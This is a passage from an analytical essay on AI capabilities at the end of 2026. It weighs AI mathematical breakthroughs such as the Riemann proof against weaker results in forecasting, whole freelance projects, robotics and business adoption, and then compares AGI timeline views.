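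We know very little about how people contributed to these results or how long the work took. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that OpenAI did not disclose the computing time, the instructions or the amount of human steering. We know more about earlier human attempts. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running open online collaborations on the Hirsch problem in 2010 and on the sunflower conjecture, a question about patterns of overlap among sets, in 2015 and 2016. Neither group solved its problem, and OpenAI later published solutions to both on the same day.

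### How far the lead in mathematics extends

Understanding AI counts 706 significant results in OpenAI's October release alone. That number matters because companies choose which successes to announce, so a few famous proofs could mislead, just as a robot video can. The Riemann hypothesis is also hard to dismiss as a problem that happened to suit AI, because people had for decades named it as a test of advanced AI.

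Almost no one expected the proof so soon. A week before it appeared, forecasters on Metaculus collectively estimated that it would come in 2035. In October, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, has a 940-page manuscript on a different possible proof, but he says it is far from ready.

It is less clear how original the AI proofs are. On 6 October OpenAI had announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis itself. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found that this proof combined many familiar ideas that nobody had managed to put together before. His first impression of the proof of the full hypothesis was that it relied on something completely different.

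AI was much worse at explaining its work. Buckmaster said the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him was the most horrendous he had ever read. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has used three AI systems to write a 265-page account of the Riemann proof, and it still has gaps.

On Morris and colleagues' grid, AI now has narrow superhuman ability at finding proofs for problems that someone has already stated. The Riemann proof is stronger evidence of what an expert can do with AI than of what AI can do alone.

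### Forecasting

In September 2026, AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). But winning a contest with many entrants takes luck as well as skill. The winner also beat only individual forecasters, who usually do better when they combine their estimates.

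Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a harder test between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots, on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small in the spring, but a year before that the professionals had led by 20 points. If the bots had kept gaining at that rate, they would have been well ahead by summer, but two rounds are too few to show whether their progress has stopped.

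Neither superforecasters nor Claude expected the mathematical results of 2026. The superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. thezvi also shows a forecast in which Claude gave an effort like Alpöge's a 0.05% chance of success within 40 days and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

### Whole projects, research choices and physical work

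The best-known test of whole paid projects is the *Remote Labor Index*, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. Reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

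That score is more than a year old, and the agents of late 2026 should do much better. It still shows that success on short tasks can be a poor predictor of success on complete jobs, because language models had already won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad when the score was recorded. OpenAI's records from 2026 also show that its agents often needed help with long jobs.

Choosing what to research is harder to test, because it can take years to learn whether a choice was good. People chose Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, and they changed the direction of the work partway through. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed testing originality by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be good evidence that AI can find important new ideas, though someone would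 still have chosen the problem for it.

Robots are furthest behind. GPT-6 Astra's failures with the plug came in October 2026, a month after AI had solved a Millennium problem.

### Adoption and productivity

If AI could already do most paid work better and more cheaply than people, businesses would have a strong reason to use it everywhere. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect from AI on operating profit, no more than before.

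In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large." He estimated that building data centres had so far raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. These increases in output come from spending on AI and from people feeling richer because of it, so they would appear even if the models were useless.

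Such figures are better evidence about the economy than about what AI can do. Companies need time to buy a new system, train staff and change how they work, and much of the data reflects models that are already out of date. The figures do show that AI's superhuman ability in mathematics has not yet made the average business much more productive.

### Why abilities are so uneven

Moravec's paradox explains part of this pattern, but not why an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis would have trouble explaining the proof. A better explanation starts with how easily a computer can check the work. If each attempt at a proof has a one in a thousand chance of success, 5,000 independent attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof. If Lean can pick it out, the failures waste only computing time. Without a checker, someone would have to find a good proof among thousands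 of bad ones. Developers can also use the same checks to train models.

Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether people will find it clear. The Riemann proof fits this pattern. Claude helped cut it from 17 million lines to 76,000, which a computer can verify, but the readable explanation is still unfinished.

Failed attempts do much more harm outside a computer. A robot that breaks a glass cannot try again with it, and a freelancer who sends a client 20 bad designs before a good one will probably lose the client. There is also far less data for training robots than for training language models.

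Forecasting fits this explanation less well. A forecaster gets only one answer per question and may wait months to learn whether it was right. But developers can train and test their systems on the many past questions with known outcomes, which are easy to score.

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects these strengths to spread. He argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including the work of improving AI. Understanding AI raises the possibility that such ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. Who is right depends largely on how much valuable work people can turn into something a computer can check. Parts of AI research qualify, such as making a training program run faster, but a wedding does not, and it can't be repeated thousands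 of times.

### Expectations at the end of 2026

Some of the people who build these systems expect general AI within a few years. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Hassabis expects AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years of October 2026. On 25 November his fellow DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

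Both men can see systems that the public cannot, and both have an interest in the success of Google's AI. Their forecasts are for roughly human-level ability, so neither gives a date for general superhuman AI. Most of the experts the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in spring expected a stricter target to take much longer. But they answered before AI had solved any Millennium problem, and some would probably give an earlier date now.

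The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Each stage has its own delays. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned buildings and jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

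The adoption figures fit their account, but it faces two good objections. Office workers can start using a chatbot without waiting for their employer to redesign anything, so AI may spread faster than electricity did. AI companies can also use their own models to speed up research long before hospitals or factories adopt them, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this has begun. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay many of the effects of superhuman AI, but it would not necessarily prevent a company from building it.

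Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The tie between Metaculus's professionals and bots is consistent with this, although not all the questions were geopolitical. If bots clearly and repeatedly beat the professionals on geopolitical questions, that would show the prediction was wrong.
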